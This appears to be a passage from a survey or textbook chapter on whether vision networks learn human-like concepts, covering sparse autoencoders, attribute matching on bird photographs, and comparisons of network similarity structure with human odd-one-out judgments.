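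Suppose a network with two neurons represents webbed feet as (1, 0), grass as (0, 1) and tractors as (0.71, 0.71). Each of the three features has its own direction, but the first neuron is active for both webbed feet and tractors.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from the representations alone. Like the autoencoders that rebuild photographs, it has an encoder and a decoder. But it rebuilds a representation instead of a photograph, and its intermediate list of numbers is usually longer than the original, with one number for each feature in its dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write the two steps as

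z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_decᵀz + b.

Here x is the network's representation of a photograph, and b is a list of constants that the SAE learns. The encoder multiplies x − b by a table of weights, W_enc, to get one number per feature, and the function σ sets negative or small numbers to zero. The resulting list, z, gives each feature's activity. The decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction, which is a row of W_dec, and adds everything up to get the rebuilt representation, x̂.

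Training lowers the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of all the activities, and λ sets its strength. Some SAEs get the same effect by keeping only the K largest activities and setting the rest to zero.

In the two-neuron network, the SAE can reconstruct the representation (1, 1) as webbed feet plus grass, each with an activity of 1, or as a tractor with an activity of 1.41. The penalty favours the tractor because its activity is less than the total of 2 for webbed feet and grass. This is sensible if tractors are common and ducks rarely stand on grass, but the SAE would then represent a duck on grass as a tractor.

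The loss doesn't refer to human attributes. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a dictionary can be large, sparse and full of nearly perpendicular directions without its features meaning anything to people. The designer also has to choose the dictionary's size. A small dictionary may combine several attributes in one feature, while a large one may split "webbed feet" into "webbed feet in water" and "webbed feet on land".

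### Matching features with bird attributes

Klotz and colleagues tested SAE features on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. People had marked which of 312 attributes each bird had, such as a cone-shaped bill, brown upperparts or a striped breast. The researchers compared four types of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, which they trained on representations from two networks. CLIP had learned by matching photographs with captions, so human descriptions influenced its features, while DINOv2 had learned from photographs alone. Most of the SAEs could use 32 features per photograph, about the average number of attributes per bird in CUB.

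In one-to-one matching, Klotz and colleagues paired each attribute with the single feature that best predicted it. They counted a feature as present whenever its activity was above zero, and measured the match by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the proportion of photographs with the feature that also show the attribute. Recall is the proportion of photographs showing the attribute that also have the feature. Suppose ten photographs show striped bellies, and a feature is active in six of them and in no other photographs. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.75.

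In many-to-one matching, a program builds a group of features for each attribute. It first picks the feature that matches best, usually giving more weight to precision than to recall. It then sets aside the photographs that feature covers and picks the feature that best matches the rest. It stops when another feature would not raise the F1, or when the group has three members. The group counts as present if any member is active. In the example, suppose a second feature is active in three of the four remaining striped birds and in one plain bird. The group's precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.9.

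The "any member" rule works well when an SAE has split an attribute into cases, such as striped bellies seen from the front and from the side, but badly when it has split the attribute into components. If one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies, a group containing both would count as present for every bird with a visible belly. Klotz and colleagues give the second kind of split as a reason for using groups, but their program cannot require both features at once. Their scores may therefore underestimate how much the features reveal about such attributes.

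Larger dictionaries also contain more features that match an attribute by chance. As a control, the researchers repeated the matching with untrained SAEs, which have random weights, and subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. The untrained score rose steadily with dictionary size, so without this correction a larger dictionary would have scored higher even if it had learned nothing.

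Groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did for both networks and all four types of SAE. When the program could use up to 20 features per attribute, half of the attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. The gain came from choosing features that complement each other. The appendix gives an example from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, with object names as the "attributes". With groups of up to ten features, one type of SAE beat its untrained version by 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 features and by 0.40 with 2,048. Combining the ten best single features gave gains of only 0.08 and 0.16.

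Single DINOv2 features matched the bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size, but groups of them did about as well as groups of CLIP features, peaking slightly higher for two types of SAE and lower for the other two. Training on captions, as CLIP does, may therefore help to concentrate an attribute in one feature. However, the CLIP network was also much larger, which could explain the difference equally well.

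Even the best groups from CLIP performed well below linear probes trained on the same representations. Ignoring how strongly each feature was active doesn't fully explain the gap, because a method that used those strengths did little better on the birds with a trained SAE than with an untrained one.

For "cone-shaped bill", the four photographs with the most active features were all correct. For "orange upperparts", three of the four showed birds with orange underparts, so the features had captured the colour but not its place on the body. For "purple underparts", none of the four was correct, probably because very few birds in the collection have them. Some apparent errors came from the labels, as when a bird with a visibly striped breast lacked the label for it.

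### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute for the wrong reason. In the COCO scenes, the feature that best matched "sports ball" produced four pictures related to tennis, one of which had no visible ball. A feature for reeds could match "striped breast" if striped birds often perched in reeds.

To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. They gave an image-editing program a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, with instructions to give the first bird that attribute without changing its pose, its other attributes or the background. After discarding 130 failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. People inspected only the pairs that a classifier flagged as doubtful. In a later blind check, people rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged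 pairs, so about a tenth of the uninspected pairs are probably faulty.

Each edit should switch on the features matched to the new attribute and switch off those matched to the old one. The score for a pair is the change in the first group minus the change in the second, where each change is 1, 0 or −1. A pair scores 2 if both groups change as expected and 0 if neither changes. Untrained SAEs averaged close to 0.

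With CLIP, TopK SAEs matched the bird attributes better as their dictionaries grew, up to 2,048 features. But they responded best to the edits when the dictionaries were small, and much worse at larger sizes. For two of the other three types of SAE, the matching and editing scores rose and fell together, and for the third the editing score stayed fairly stable. With DINOv2, TopK's response to the edits declined less, and one type of SAE responded best with the largest dictionaries.

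Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. For the birds, a shortage of photographs may be part of the problem with larger dictionaries, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The CUB training set has only about 6,000 photographs, fewer than two per feature in the largest dictionary. Two types of SAE became worse at rebuilding new representations as their dictionaries grew, which is a sign of overfitting. COCO has many more photographs, and there the rebuilding improved steadily with dictionary size. Even so, when the researchers removed single objects from COCO scenes, three of the four types of SAE trained on CLIP responded less correctly at the largest sizes.

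Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups matched to attributes that an edit left unchanged. On the birds, an average of 21% of these groups switched on or off. The researchers consider this low, but if they counted all 310 other attributes, changing one bird's breast would have switched about 65 other groups. Some of this is expected, because groups can share a feature. For example, a feature for "yellow" could belong to the groups for yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats.

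### Scoring features without a list of attributes

Few collections have a list of attributes as detailed as CUB's, so researchers have also tried to score features without such a list. A common measure, the monosemanticity score, rates the similarity of the photographs that activate a feature. Klotz and colleagues found that this score hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activity. Another measure, which compares each photograph's nearest neighbours before and after the SAE encodes it, was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones. A good score on either measure is therefore little evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

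Chiaburu and colleagues used a language model as a stand-in for a human judge. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each photograph into 16 squares and have a captioning program describe the textures, shapes and colours in each one.
2. Show a language model the captions for five photographs in which a feature was very active, along with its activity in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
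3. Give the model its own explanation and the captions for ten more photographs, half of them chosen at random, and ask it to predict the feature's activity in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

A feature with a simple meaning should get a score near 1. The researchers tested all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three networks and three photograph collections. The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in the networks' representations, but their mean scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. An SAE can therefore rebuild a representation accurately from features that this method can't explain.

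Training on captions or category labels gave no clear advantage. Averaged over the nine combinations for each network, the scores were 0.26 for DINOv2, 0.23 for SigLIP, which learned from captions, and 0.19 for a network trained on category labels.

The low scores are weaker evidence against the features than they may seem. The captioning program was given only one square at a time and told to describe only visual details, so a good feature for "duck" could get a low score because no caption mentioned a duck. Some of the SAEs were also far from sparse, and one type had about half of its features active at once. The sparsest type had fewer than 1% active and the highest average score of the three, 0.35.

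Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with six other measures of SAEs, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the monosemanticity score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The new score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. The choice of measure could therefore change which SAE a researcher judges the most interpretable.

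The researchers also asked 16 people to repeat the language model's scoring for two features, which the model had labelled "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the model's (r = 0.62), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be very weak or very strong. Both features describe surroundings, so the check doesn't show whether the method works for an animal's parts or patterns.

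*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with 72 people. The participants chose the image that best represented a learned concept, picked out an image that didn't belong, and named the concept. They found the concepts more intuitive than those from earlier methods. The network had no labels for its concepts, but it learned from category labels such as the species of a bird. The study therefore supports the idea that a teacher who supplies only categories can help a machine find understandable features.

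### Features that people would not name

Searching for features that match human attributes can't reveal what the remaining features do. Fel and colleagues instead examined which of their 32,000 DINOv2 features linear probes relied on for different tasks. To estimate depth, the probes used features for converging lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and blurred texture, all of which people also use to judge distance. To outline objects, the probes used features that were active along edges, whether the edge belonged to an ear or a tower.

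Other features described the whole picture instead of anything in it. DINOv2 has a few extra slots, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the photograph. Hundreds of features were active only there, and the ones the researchers examined responded to things like lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. A photographer could name these, but no one would list them as attributes of a bird. Three more features were active in every photograph and indicated whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom.

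The strangest features, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features, helped to classify photographs. For rabbits, one of the three most important features was active nearly everywhere except on the rabbit. It disappeared when the researchers covered the rabbit, so it wasn't a feature for background. People have no word for "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here", but such a feature could still make a good predicate in Vapnik's sense, because its average over a whole picture indicates whether the picture contains a rabbit.

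A feature may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, note that a CLIP feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to the texture of fur. To tell such cases apart, they cropped each photograph twice, moving the second crop by one patch, and compared where a feature was active in the area the crops shared. The active locations stayed in place for features that depended on local details but often moved for those that depended on the wider scene. Two features with the same name could therefore respond most strongly to the same photographs but respond differently to a dog without visible fur.

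### Does the network lack the attributes, or does the SAE miss them?

Linear probes can read the bird attributes from CLIP's representations better than SAE features can, so the information is there. SAE features may do worse because the network doesn't represent "striped breast" as a single feature, and the probe has to combine several features to detect it. Or the network may represent it as a single feature that the SAE fails to isolate. One way to tell which is to keep the network the same and change only the SAE.

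Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) did this with DINOv2 in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches of a photograph would not change its loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour one feature that covers a whole duck over several features that each cover scattered bits of it. In practice, a feature often misses patches in the middle of an object. The researchers added a penalty when neighbouring patches used different features, and set aside a second group of features for small local details.

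They tested the result on scenes in which people had outlined and named things such as grass, ceilings and staircases. For each category, they compared the F1 of the best single feature with that of a linear probe. With a TopK SAE, the best features reached 57.5% of the probe's F1 on average, and adding the new penalty raised this to 65.4%. The features learned with the penalty were also more consistent within each outlined region, though the SAE reconstructed the representations less accurately. Since the network hadn't changed, the TopK SAE without the penalty must have missed some structure that was already there.

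The pressure to use few features causes another problem, called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "bird" and another for "duck". It would have to activate both to represent a duck. If the duck feature also includes everything about birds, the SAE can activate that feature alone. The "bird" feature then stays off for ducks and comes to mean "birds other than ducks", whereas people keep their general concept of a bird when they learn about ducks.

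In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for general features that were active whenever certain more specific ones were. They compared six types of SAE on several networks. With CLIP, most of the hierarchies had little below the second level. One type, which trains with several degrees of sparsity at once, produced deeper ones. In one example, it placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed angels under birds, presumably because of their wings.

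Even when a general and a specific feature were active together, their strengths were often inconsistent, because a strongly active specific feature tended to suppress the general one. Grandien and colleagues found similar trends with CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of the language model Gemma 4, so they attribute these problems mainly to how SAEs are trained. The choice of network still had some effect. With CLIP, one general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP had learned from captions, and this grouping makes sense only in English, where all three can be called pools.

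Two SAEs trained on the same representations can learn many different features, which should not happen if SAEs only uncovered features that already existed in a network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only 30% of their features. For a much smaller model, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, they shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

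Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would recognise, so failing to find "webbed feet" in one SAE isn't good evidence that the network lacks that feature. Older types of SAE that use a sparsity penalty shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

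*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the missing features, using 96 SAEs trained on another language model, GPT-2. Most features were stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

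The unstable features differed in direction from one SAE to the next, but together they spanned nearly the same part of the space, so they weren't just noise. The ducks drawn from a size and a brightness had the same ambiguity, because two mixtures of size and brightness described every picture equally well. In such cases, an SAE can find the right part of the space but has no basis for choosing the axes within it. It may be meaningless to ask which of the possible features the network "really" uses.

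Fel and colleagues made their DINOv2 features more reproducible by requiring each direction to be a mixture of representations that the network had produced, but they doubt that single directions are the right way to describe concepts. They suggest that each patch's representation combines its positions within several sets of examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a region around typical examples. This resembles the human categories that Rosch and Mervis studied, in which some members are more typical than others. Fel and colleagues found that mixtures of ten examples per image could rebuild its patches about as well as the SAE. They consider this compatible with their proposal but not proof of it. If they are right, an SAE would tend to split one concept into many directions.

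The SAE therefore seems to cause much of the mismatch with human attributes, but probably not all of it. Even the improved features of Mencattini and colleagues reached only about two thirds of the probe's F1, and the test categories were mostly whole objects and surfaces, which should be easier to isolate than the pattern on a bird's breast. The improvement also depended on people adding the assumption that neighbouring patches usually belong to the same thing. Better assumptions of this kind might allow an SAE to isolate many more human attributes without labels. But that would not show that the network had already separated them, because the assumptions would have helped determine which features the SAE found.

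## Do networks group objects as people do?

Two networks can have different features and still place the same objects close together. In the example of ducks drawn from a size and a brightness, any two ducks are exactly as far apart when described by the mixed numbers u and v as when described by size and brightness. We can therefore compare which objects networks treat as similar without deciding which features they "really" use. We can also compare a network with people this way, even though nobody can observe people's features directly.

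### The odd-one-out data

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs of three objects and asked which one was least like the others. The photographs came from THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object with names in American English. Someone who sees a duck, a hen and a tractor will probably pick the tractor, which tells us that they see the duck and the hen as more like each other than like the tractor. If a swan replaces the tractor, they may pick the hen.

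There are 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the 1,854 objects. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people and fitted a model that describes each object by 66 non-negative numbers. People can interpret most of these dimensions, such as one for animals and another for desserts. The model correctly predicted 64% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 33% for guessing.

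No model that makes the same prediction for everyone could do much better, because people disagree about how to group the objects and such a model can match only their average grouping. The researchers put the limit at about 68%. The limit rose to 86% when the same person saw the same three objects twice, but only 16 to 20 other trials separated the repeats, so people may have remembered their answers.

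The ugly duckling theorem shows that similarity depends on how much weight each property gets. The 66 dimensions are an estimate of the weights people use when they look at photographs with no particular purpose.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether two systems agree about which things are alike. Researchers first measure how different each pair of objects is in each system, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two objects' lists of numbers. They then rank the pairs in each system and correlate the rankings. Suppose three objects have these differences:

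| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck and hen | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hen and tractor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Duck and tractor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Network A puts the pairs in the same order as people, so its score is 1, even though its differences are much less pronounced. Network B may be responding to the farmyard behind the hen and the tractor. It swaps the first two ranks, so the rank correlation is

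1 − 6(1² + 1² + 0²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5.

We can also predict an odd one out from each network by finding the closest pair and picking the object left over. This gives the tractor for network A and the duck for network B.

A linear probe could still separate ducks from hens perfectly in network B, because it can learn a large weight for a feature that barely affects the distances. RSA fits no weights, so it tests whether the distinctions that matter most to people also account for most of the differences in the network.

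### What 162 vision networks have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which groupings recur across networks. They gave 12 photographs of every THINGS object to 162 networks, some trained with category labels, some with captions and some with neither. For each network, they calculated the similarity between every two photographs and summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions, which gave 8,100 dimensions in all. Each dimension is a list of numbers, one per photograph, showing how strongly each photograph belongs to it.

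To compare two networks, a program pairs up their dimensions one to one so that the total match is as high as possible. The match between dimensions w and v is

s = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).

Suppose the photographs show a duck, a hen, a tractor and a lorry. One network might have a dimension for birds, (1, 1, 0, 0), and the closest dimension in another network might be for ducks only, (1, 0, 0, 0). The match between them is 1/(2 × 1), or 0.5. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 networks, corrected for the match expected if the photographs were shuffled.

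The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical maximum was about 0.84, because even repeated analyses of the same network matched only that well, so the most universal dimensions reached roughly two thirds of it. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to the minimum.

Mahner and colleagues then recruited people online to judge 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, the raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest values and said whether these shared a kind of object or an idea, a visual appearance, both, or neither. The raters answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They saw a shared kind or idea, such as animals or food, in 80% of the most universal dimensions. The raters were only moderately consistent, but a measure that doesn't depend on them gave a similar result. In the most universal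 tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind.

Removing a model-specific dimension harmed the description of a network's similarities about as much, on average, as removing a universal one. This suggests that the uninterpretable dimensions are not just noise from the analysis, since removing noise should do little harm. A large part of what makes two photographs similar for a given network is therefore peculiar to that network and makes no sense to people.

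Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its universality. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, the type of architecture had no reliable effect. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet had no reliable effect either. Seven CLIP networks trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality.

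This conclusion is less secure for the training task than for size. In a comparison of only ten self-supervised networks, the contrastive ones scored 1.76 standard deviations higher, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The task clearly mattered in another group of 25 networks, which shared an architecture and a set of photographs. Those trained to classify objects had the highest universality and those trained to remove noise from pictures had the lowest, though all 25 scored below the typical network in the full set. The photographs also matter in extreme cases, since a network trained only on faces was about half as universal as networks trained on varied objects. Many designs seem to lead to the shared dimensions as long as the pictures are varied and the task isn't too narrow.

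The universal dimensions also fit people better. Networks with higher universality more accurately predicted both the THINGS choices (r = 0.76) and activity in the part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (r = 0.74). The more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, and the less universal half predicted 37%. The difference is reliable, but 42% is much closer to the rate expected from guessing than to the 64% predicted by the model fitted to people's choices.

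Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found that the dimensions networks share are the ones most similar to human brain activity. Keeping fewer than ten of each network's most universal dimensions had little effect on this similarity. An earlier study of fewer networks, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found mostly visual dimensions rather than conceptual ones. The two results are compatible if networks share the conceptual dimensions but each also has many visual dimensions of its own.

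### Does the world determine the concepts?

One explanation of the shared dimensions is that the world really is divided up this way, so any good learner will find the same divisions. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

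John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar claim about concepts. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, only a small part of the information about most systems matters far away from them. For example, someone across a pond can see that there is a duck but not how each feather lies. On this hypothesis, human concepts are summaries of the information that matters far away, and a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

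Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such agreement is guaranteed. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the feet and bills of birds on a farm that has only ducks and hens. Alice uses the concept "duck or hen", which meets two conditions:

- Once she knows the kind of bird, its feet tell her nothing more about its bill (mediation).
- She can work out the kind from the feet alone or from the bill alone (redundancy).

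Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's concept can be worked out from any concept of Bob's that meets the first condition. The feet reveal whether the bird has a duck's bill or a hen's, and Bob's concept has to account for everything the feet reveal about the bill, so it must include the kind of bird. They also proved the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her concept meets both conditions. Approximate versions of the results hold when the conditions are nearly met.

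The theorem guarantees less than the hypothesis claims. Bob's "concept" could be a complete record of the bird's feet, which meets the first condition. The kind of bird can be worked out from this record even if Bob hasn't singled it out, just as a linear probe can find a category that a network doesn't represent separately. There may also be no concept that meets both conditions. If the light on the farm varies, a duck with brightly lit feet will usually have a brightly lit bill as well, so "duck or hen" no longer accounts for everything the feet reveal about the bill. A concept that combined the kind of bird with its brightness might, but people don't normally combine the two. Finally, real networks don't all make the same predictions.

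### How much do networks agree?

Huh and colleagues tested convergence between vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision network finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the proportion of items that appear on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. On average, the lists share 1.35 of their ten items, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

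When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008. In the smaller set, the nearest match for a car might be any other car, so both networks find it. Among millions, the vision network may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Agreement stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items. The researchers conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them.

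Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the test itself. In a larger collection, the ten nearest items are closer to the original, so the networks have to agree about finer differences. A falling score is therefore no evidence that networks are becoming less alike, though this doesn't undermine the conclusion about broad categories. Pairs of vision networks kept their agreement in the larger collections, so networks that learn from pictures may share fine distinctions even if networks that learn from text don't share them.

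A second dispute concerns measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher scores by chance. CKA scores rise when representations are longer lists of numbers, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from two networks, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the procedure with the pictures and captions shuffled. After this correction, the trend towards higher CKA in larger networks largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. They suggest that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

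*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the surviving measures differ from the others both in looking only at close neighbours and in comparing relations instead of distances. The study therefore tested relations across the whole collection, using the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and found agreement there too. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a real trend. With fixed layers, CKA still rose with the size of the language model after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether representations are converging as a whole.

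Some of the agreement may come from how people design networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so training had made them less alike. This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on raw CKA, but it matters less for the universal dimensions of Mahner and colleagues, since untrained vision networks had almost none of them.

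*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations don't show what the networks represent. Suppose two networks respond in the same way to ducks and to wooden decoys. Both may represent ducks and mistake decoys for them, or both may represent things that look like ducks. We can't determine which by comparing the two networks.

The agreement could also come from the choice of images rather than from how the world is divided. Nearly all these networks learned from photographs that people took, usually of things that people have names for, and THINGS contains only objects with names. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set of networks, though broad, is biased towards systems suited to tasks that people find useful. Their results are good evidence that different learners find the same broad kinds in human photographs, but they don't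 show whether a learner that saw the world in some other way would find them too.

### Training on eight broad classes

If the shared dimensions mostly concern broad kinds, a network might group objects as people do after learning only those kinds. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a few very broad classes.

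The researchers obtained the classes from a trained network, such as CLIP. They found the direction along which its representations of the ImageNet photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median. For CLIP, this separated natural things from manufactured ones. A second direction split the photographs again, giving four classes, and a third gave eight. They then trained a new network from scratch to predict these classes, and used RSA to compare it with the 66 human dimensions.

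The network trained on eight classes from CLIP matched human similarity judgments better than one trained on the usual 1,000 categories. It also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP itself, although Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether those differences could be due to chance. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs did better than a network trained on the 1,000 categories with a hundred times as many.

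Broad classes help only if they capture something about the objects. Networks trained to sort the photographs into classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and colour, matched brain activity in people and macaques less well than an untrained network did. In the main experiments, the information about objects came from the source network.

How unsupervised the method is therefore depends on how the source learned.

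| Source of the classes | What people supplied | Fewest classes that beat the 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 2 |
| AlexNet, an early vision network | Category labels | 2 |
| A transformer trained on ImageNet | Category labels | 2 |
| DINOv3 | No labels or captions | 8 |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns | The hierarchy and category labels | 10 |

The DINOv3 result is the most relevant here because no step required labels, though people had chosen the training photographs. DINOv3 learned its representations from photographs alone, a program computed the classes, and the new network learned from those classes. Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These beat the 1,000 categories too, but did slightly worse than the eight classes from CLIP.

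A label for one of eight classes contains at most three bits of information. But as Mehta and Bonner point out, this doesn't limit how much the source network had to learn before choosing the classes. Vapnik's "swims like a duck" is equally short and also depends on earlier knowledge.

The test favours broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner count 205 living things among the 1,854 objects, so three objects chosen at random will all be living things only about once in 750 tries. Most choices are like the one between a duck, a hen and a tractor, rather than the one between a duck, a swan and a hen. This would explain why a network that had learned only to separate natural from manufactured things could beat one trained on 1,000 categories. Its success shows that people's judgments across all objects depend heavily on a few broad distinctions, but not that the network has anything like the concept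 of a duck.

The researchers also report that the eight-class network did better in all ten broad groups they examined, from living things to clothing. But they compared each object's similarities to all the other objects, most of which belonged to other groups, so this still doesn't test whether the network arranges birds relative to one another as people do.

### Training on human judgments, or without them

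The most direct way to make a network agree with people is to train it on their judgments. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, then used its representations to adjust several large vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people on a range of similarity tests and did better on other tasks, such as classifying unusual kinds of pictures. Networks can therefore learn a more human-like grouping and benefit from it. But because this grouping came from human judgments, the result isn't evidence that it would emerge without them.

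Mahner and colleagues found that eight of nine networks adjusted in this way had become more universal. This suggests that some of what people add is structure that different networks already share.

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, improved the match without using human judgments. They suggest that people's representations are organised for learning new distinctions quickly, since the same apple may matter to a painter for its colour and to a hungry person as a fruit. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a network to pick up new distinctions in this way. The network sees a series of photographs and must work out a hidden rule, such as "small animals", from feedback on the earlier ones. The rule changes with each new series.

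The researchers trained a linear transformation of the representations from each of four existing networks (CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder) as part of this process. The transformed representations predicted the THINGS choices better for all four networks. They also did better on nearly all parts of Levels, a test by Muttenthaler and colleagues that includes sets of three pictures from one category, which makes the result more informative than a gain on THINGS alone. In another experiment, people learned hidden rules by trial and error, and the new representations predicted their choices better for all four networks. When people learned which pictures earned rewards, predictions improved only for DINOv3 and the masked autoencoder.

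To find out what caused the gains, Demircan and colleagues trained another version on the same rules but gave each rule a fixed output, so the network didn't have to work out which rule applied. This version usually gained less than the original. Rules about textures and object parts also worked less well than rules about whole kinds of object.

The rules came from SAE features of CLIP, which learned from captions, so DINOv3 may have benefited partly from human descriptions of pictures, even though nobody gave it similarity judgments. The version with fixed outputs had the same rules, so access to captions can't explain the whole benefit. If rules taken from DINOv3's own SAE features worked equally well, that would be much stronger evidence that human-like grouping can emerge from pictures alone.

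### Self-supervised, labelled and captioned networks

We can't learn much about the effect of captions by comparing ready-made networks, because CLIP was usually trained on far more pictures as well. Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks trained on the same 15 million photographs. Some learned by contrasting pictures, some by matching pictures with captions, and some by both. The networks trained only to match pictures with captions had the lowest universality, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. With so few networks, the comparison could have missed a considerable effect in either direction.

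The usual tests may also underrate self-supervised networks, many of which have a projection head that researchers discard after training. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) found that at least one layer of the head consistently matched the THINGS judgments better than the last layer researchers keep. The layers that best captured which objects appear together in scenes also tended to match human judgments best. People may judge a cup and a kettle to be alike partly because they see them together, and a network can learn from crops of kitchen photographs that the two appear together. The evidence is only correlational, so some other property of these layers could explain the match.

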